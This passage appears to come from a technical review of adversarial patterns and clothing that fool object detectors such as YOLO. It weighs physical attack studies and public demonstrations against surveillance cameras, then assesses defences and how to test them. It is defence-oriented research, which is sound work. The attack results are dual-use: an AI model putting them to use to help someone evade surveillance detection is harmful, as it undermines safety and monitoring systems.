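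*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026), which also used a model car, reports physical success rates of 66% to 73% for different groups of detectors. These were lower than in simulation, which the study attributes mainly to differences between the simulated and real scenes. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) projected patterns onto small 3D-printed cars in near darkness instead of printing the patterns. The paper describes AP50 as unreliable for so few images, and projection in a dark room is a poor test of how paint would work in daylight.

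Di and colleagues also photographed their patterned car in the evening, when YOLOv5 missed it in 7.6% of cases, compared with 17.0% by day. They suggest that the camera recorded less of the pattern's fine detail in dim light, but they report no evening results for the plain car. Faster R-CNN missed the patterned car in only 0.5% of evening cases, far less often than it had missed the plain car by day, so the car may have been easier to detect in the evening photographs even without a pattern.

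In images taken by a drone directly overhead, the detectors labelled the patterned car as objects such as "snowboard" and "cell phone". The roof fills most of that view and hides the wheels, which could make the pattern more effective. The team took only 26 overhead images and reports no comparison with the plain car. Detectors trained on everyday photographs might also mislabel an unpatterned car from above.

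### Stronger outdoor results and public demonstrations

Yan and colleagues reported much stronger outdoor results in June 2026. They printed a computed pattern on a long-sleeved T-shirt and trousers and filmed the wearer from a drone, in different poses and from different distances and angles. They conclude that the pattern remained effective against several detectors, including YOLOv3 and YOLOv8.

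These results are compatible with the car test because the clothes covered most of the wearer's body and the search had included the changes in distance and angle that a drone would encounter. The heat-sensitive shirt described earlier also had the advantage of covering much of the wearer's body.

The outdoor evidence is still hard to assess. Yan and colleagues show the physical success rates only in a chart and don't report how often the detectors missed the same person in ordinary clothes. Someone who looks small from a drone may be hard to detect in any clothing. The rates also come from frames of continuous video, so they represent few independent trials.

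The printed pattern was computed to fool Faster R-CNN, so its effect on YOLO depended on how well it transferred between detectors. In digital tests with a confidence threshold of 0.5, it hid people from YOLOv8 in 66% of cases, from YOLOv9 in 56% and from YOLOv3 in 40%. A pattern computed for YOLOv8 hid people from that version in 67% of cases but from YOLOv9 in only 14%, so a good result on one version of YOLO does not reliably predict the result on another.

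Two public demonstrations in 2026 attracted attention, but neither was a controlled test. In August, the security researcher Bill Swearingen and the video company Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with a computed pattern and drove it past a Flock surveillance camera. According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), Swearingen said the test proved the pattern effective, and that the patterns could defeat all 11 open-source detection algorithms tried so far. The article gives no detection rates and no comparison with the uncovered car. In September, the artist Simon Weckert demonstrated a green and pink shirt to a reporter. Koebler (2026), in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, reports that the "person" box disappeared when the shirt was held up in front of a camera running YOLO and returned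 when it was taken away. Holding up any shirt covers much of the body, and the demonstration lacked a control with a plain shirt held the same way. Weckert said the shirt works on YOLO but couldn't promise it would work on Berlin's police cameras, because the police haven't revealed which software they use.

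## Making detectors less sensitive to colour changes

Ordinary paint and computed patterns need different remedies. A detector trained on more varied photographs may learn to recognise a green stop sign, but it can still miss a sign with a computed pattern.

### Random colour changes during training

Training software usually alters each photograph at random every time it passes the photograph to the network, a technique called data augmentation. By default, Ultralytics' YOLO software shifts the hue and rescales the saturation and brightness. The last column of the table shows how much the blue dye changed the yellow surface in the earlier example, calculated from the values in the image file:

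| Property | Default setting | Random change in training | Change from the dye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 0.015 | −5.4° to +5.4° | about 86° |
| Saturation | 0.7 | × 0.3 to × 1.7 | × 0.58 |
| Brightness (HSV value) | 0.4 | × 0.6 to × 1.4 | × 0.59 |

The hue setting is a fraction of the colour circle, so 0.015 means 5.4°, about a sixteenth of the shift from the dye. Default training therefore covers the dye's effect on saturation and nearly all of its effect on brightness, but very little of its effect on hue. The hue setting is meant to prepare a detector for changes in lighting, not for repainted objects. Ultralytics gives the example of a banana that looks yellower in the sun and greener indoors.

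A hue setting of about 0.24 would include the dye's full shift. The robot-tool experiment showed that YOLO can learn to tolerate large hue shifts when its training images include them. But the software shifts the hue of the whole photograph, so the training images still never show a green car on a street with normal colours.

Two other options produce larger changes. One, which is off by default, swaps the red and blue channels. This turns the yellow surface greenish blue, with a hue of 190°, but leaves a pure green unchanged. The other converts one in a hundred photographs to greyscale, but only if the user has installed an image-editing package called Albumentations, so two laboratories with identical settings may train slightly different detectors.

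The same settings have also had different effects in different releases. Ultralytics' *hyp evolution* lists the same three numbers for YOLOv5, but the older code, which appears in the yolort library, multiplies the hue by a factor between 0.985 and 1.015 instead of adding a shift. So before rounding, a yellow at 50° moves by less than 1°, a blue at 240° moves by up to 3.6°, and a pure red at 0° doesn't move at all. In March 2025, Y-T-G's *ultralytics 8.3.83 Revert saturation and value augmentation to relative shift* (2025) fixed a hue bug in the newer software and restored the multiplication for saturation and brightness. A report on a colour test should therefore give the software version used for training as well as the settings. The software also saves a few batches of altered photographs at the start of each training run, so anyone with access to them can see which colours the network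 received.

### Training on objects in unusual colours

The developer can change only the object's colour by photographing repainted objects, recolouring objects in existing photographs or rendering three-dimensional models. Ten hues spaced 36° apart on the colour wheel would leave no hue more than 18° from a training example. Each colour should appear against the same range of backgrounds, or the network may learn that purple cars occur only in car parks.

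If only the oddly coloured cars in the training images have a seam left by editing, the network may use the seam to find them and then miss a car that someone has really painted. Editing some cars into their normal colours makes the seam less useful. Adding a few photographs of really painted cars shows the network the gloss of paint and how it hides markings, which software edits leave out.

Retraining YOLO on unusually coloured objects is a reasonable response to gaps in the training colours, but none of the experiments described here did this and then tested the detector on painted objects. Nobody has measured how much of the lost detection performance it would recover.

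Ultralytics advises users to choose changes to training images that match what the detector will receive in use. Purple crates in the training set are of little use for a robot that only handles yellow ones. A surveillance system may have to detect a car that someone has repainted to evade it, so its training set has to include colours that are rare in ordinary traffic.

### The cost when colour defines the class

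Large hue shifts can remove information that the detector needs. Suppose ripe fruit has a hue of 20° and unripe fruit a hue of 80°. Their hues don't overlap with the default shifts, but they do once the shifts exceed 30° either way. With shifts of up to 86°, about 65% of the altered photographs of ripe fruit have a hue that altered unripe fruit can also have. The labels stay the same, so training weakens the link between hue and ripeness.

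The network may recover some of this information from the leaves, because their hue shifts by the same amount as the fruit's. When the fruit fills the frame, there are no leaves to compare it with.

Swapping the colour channels would do more damage in the toy factory described earlier, where the classes are red, blue and white workpieces. A red piece would turn blue but keep the label "red", so the software would train the detector on mislabelled images.

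Training with strong colour changes can make a detector worse at judging ripeness. One way to limit this is to use the detector only to find the fruit and have a separate classifier, trained on normal colours, judge whether it is ripe. Dye could make the classifier misjudge ripeness, but the system would still find the fruit. Training with colour changes should harm car detection less, because a car's class doesn't depend on its colour, though a detector that relies less on colour may be worse at separating a car from its background.

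### Training against computed patterns

Random colour changes are unlikely to include the arrangement of colours that an attacker's search would find. In adversarial training, developers search for such arrangements by attacking the detector, then add the resulting images to its training set with the correct labels and train it again.

Winter and colleagues compared several versions of this method in their February 2026 benchmark. They retrained YOLOv3 on attacked photographs and measured its mAP on ordinary photographs and under attack. EBAD aims to produce wrong labels, OSFD any kind of error, and PhantomSponges false boxes:

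| Photographs used for retraining | No attack | Strongest EBAD | OSFD | PhantomSponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.8% | 28.1% | 8.3% | 63.9% |
| Strongest EBAD | 68.7% | 66.0% | 49.4% | 64.7% |
| OSFD | 73.5% | 53.5% | 69.1% | 65.4% |
| 75% OSFD, 25% strongest EBAD | 73.0% | 64.8% | 68.9% | 67.4% |

Retraining on a mixture of two attacks gave nearly the best result against both of them, but lowered the score on ordinary photographs by 2.8 points. It also helped against CAA, which wasn't in the mixture. At CAA's stronger setting, mAP was 69.6%, compared with 17.1% after retraining on ordinary photographs. Winter and colleagues conclude that strong attacks with different aims make the best training set.

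Adding ordinary photographs to the training set improved detection on ordinary photographs much less than it weakened detection under OSFD. When the share of CAA images fell from 100% to 25%, mAP on ordinary photographs rose by about 2 points, but mAP under OSFD fell from 53.0% to 23.0%.

Ordinary retraining, without the defence, also improved some results. It raised mAP under a weak version of EBAD from 22.0% to 48.7%, probably because the new photographs came from the same collection as the test photographs. Comparing the defended detector only with the original would wrongly count this gain as an effect of the defence.

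Because the benchmark leaves out patches and physical attacks, the figures don't measure how well the retrained YOLOv3 would detect a patterned car. Winter and colleagues also appear to have reused attack images computed before the retraining. An attacker with access to the new weights could run the search again.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, filmed people in patterned shirts and trousers and tested Faster R-CNN, including a version trained to resist small changes to the whole image. Clothes designed to fool the ordinary detector hid the wearer from it in 96% of frames, but from the trained version in only 5%. Training on digital attacks can therefore help against a real garment. But when the team designed new clothes to fool the trained version, they hid the wearer from it in 77% of frames. The test had only two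 wearers, but the difference is very large.

Adversarial training aimed directly at physical attacks also exists. *PBCAT* (2025) proposes a version built around patches.

### Choosing a different type of detector

A developer might instead replace YOLO with a detector that attacks seldom transfer to. In the benchmark, the transformer-based detector DINO lost less than 5% of its mAP under every attack except OSFD. Under OSFD it lost 15% to 40%, depending on the model used to compute the attack. Winter and colleagues conclude that current attacks transfer poorly to modern transformer-based detectors.

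This conclusion fits DINO better than it fits transformers in general. DETR, an older transformer detector, lost about 90% or more of its mAP under OSFD. Mask R-CNN with a transformer backbone lost 78% to 86% under attacks computed for other models. DINO was also the most accurate of the seven detectors on ordinary photographs, so its resistance may come partly from better training. The benchmark included no attack computed for DINO itself, so it provides little evidence of how well DINO would resist an attacker who has its weights.

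### Removing suspicious regions

Software can also search an image for regions that look like an attack and cover them before the detector processes it. Ilina, Tereshonok and Ziyadinov (2025), in *Increasing Neural-Based Pedestrian Detectors’ Robustness to Adversarial Patch Attacks Using Anomaly Localization*, do this without training on any attack:

1. A network trained on clean photographs converts the image to greyscale and rebuilds it in colour. It has never seen a computed pattern, so it rebuilds one badly.
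2. The software measures the difference between the original and rebuilt images at each pixel, then divides this error map into squares of 8 by 8 pixels.
3. A statistical method picks out squares with unusual errors and groups those that lie close together.
4. If the pixel values in a group hardly correlate with those around it, the software fills the group with its average colour.

On 288 photographs of pedestrians, a digital patch lowered YOLOv3's mAP50 from 93.4% to 46.8%. The defence raised it to 81.0% and left the score on clean photographs almost unchanged, at 93.6%. Ilina and colleagues tested the defence only on pedestrians and with one detector. They warn that the thresholds may not suit other data, that the method slows video processing, and that it may fail when brightness changes sharply.

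Plain recolouring could cause a further problem, which the team didn't test. A network that colours a greyscale picture predicts each colour from what it learned in training, so it would probably make a green stop sign red. The large difference between the predicted and actual colours might lead the software to classify the sign as an attack and fill it with a flat colour, which would erase the lettering.

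Lee, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *SSIM-Based Autoencoder Modeling to Defeat Adversarial Patch Attacks*, use a neural network to rebuild the whole image before YOLOv8 or Faster R-CNN searches it for traffic signs. They trained it in competition with a program that kept making new patches. Two kinds of patch attack had reduced mAP to about 22%, and the defence raised it to 91.5%. The patches were digital and covered only part of each sign, so the network had some of the original surface to work from.

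A pattern that covers most of an object leaves a defence much less of the original surface to work from. Zhang and colleagues tested nine defences, including several that remove or smooth suspicious regions. They first found that enlarging an ordinary patch could cancel the benefit of one defence. They then tested a single set of clothes, designed with some of the defences in mind, which hid the wearer in at least 65% of frames against every defence. Their experiments used Faster R-CNN and, in simulation, a single-stage detector called FCOS, so the percentages may differ for YOLO.

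The same study shows that a defence can make a detector miss harmless objects. In simulation, Faster R-CNN detected people in clothes with random patterns with an average precision of 88.5%. A defence that cuts out suspected patches lowered this to 48.5%, presumably because it removed much of the clothing. Tests of such a defence should include brightly patterned clothes not designed as attacks. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) presents a newer method that is meant to handle both patches and patterns that cover whole garments.

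### Adding a thermal camera or more frames

A thermal camera records heat instead of visible colour, so it may still detect a person whose clothes match the background. Colour can still affect the thermal image indirectly, since dark paint warms up more in the sun. Thermal images also can't replace colour images for tasks that depend on colour, such as judging whether fruit is ripe.

Attackers can target visible-light and thermal cameras together. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes clothes that combine printed colours with a material that changes the thermal image. The researchers tested the clothes against several ways of combining the two cameras, including a pair of separate YOLO11 detectors. On average, the clothes hid the wearer in 99.6% of digital tests and 71.0% of physical ones.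 The researchers had full access to the detectors when designing the clothes, so this is close to the worst case. Adding a thermal camera should still help against ordinary paint, which isn't designed to change an object's heat pattern.

Combining several video frames helps most when the view changes between them. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, most defences worked best when the wearer stood side-on, which showed less of the pattern. From the front, the clothes hid the wearer more than 80% of the time against every defence. Someone who turns around may therefore be detected at some point, but someone who walks straight towards the camera may stay hidden throughout.

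The rule for combining frames also affects how many people the system misses and how many false alarms it raises. Suppose a detector misses a person in 65% of frames and reports a person who isn't there in 2%. If the frames were independent and the system reported a person whenever at least one of five frames had a detection, it would miss the person only 12% of the time, but the false alarm rate would rise to about 10%. Requiring a detection in at least three of the five frames would remove nearly all the false alarms, but the system would miss the person more often than if it used a single frame. Real frames resemble each other, so the benefit of accepting any detection would be smaller.

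### Checking a retrained detector

The first check is to run the original and retrained detectors on the same photographs of painted objects. The light, camera and paint are then identical, and any difference comes from the detectors. The test should also include colours that the developer left out of the retraining. Suppose a tester has photographs of 40 objects before painting and in two different paints, and counts how many each detector finds:

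| Photographs | Original detector | Retrained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 34 | 33 |
| Green paint, included in retraining | 24 | 32 |
| Purple paint, left out of retraining | 23 | 25 |

The retrained detector has learned to recognise green objects, but it has improved little on purple ones. If the tester had used only green paint, the detector would have seemed much less sensitive to colour than it is. Random hue shifts during training make it harder to choose a test colour that is new to the detector. With shifts of up to 40°, training on a green at 120° also covers every hue from 80° to 160°, so a bluish green at 150° wouldn't be a fair test.

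Forty objects are too few to show that accuracy on untreated objects has not dropped. Even if the retrained detector found all 34 objects that the original had found, it could still miss up to 8.4% of the objects the original detects (95% upper limit). With 300 such objects and no misses, the limit would be 1%. The tester should therefore also run the detector's usual test set and check each class separately, especially any class defined by colour.

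The original and retrained detectors should both use the confidence threshold planned for deployment. Retraining can raise confidence scores generally, so the detector finds more painted objects but also reports more false ones. Counting false detections in photographs without the objects would reveal this. A third detector, retrained for the same time on ordinary photographs, would show how much of the improvement comes from the new colours.

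If the detector also has to resist computed patterns, the tester needs to compute a new pattern against the retrained weights. Testing with the old pattern can make a defence look far stronger than it is, as the change from 5% to 77% in the clothing experiment shows.
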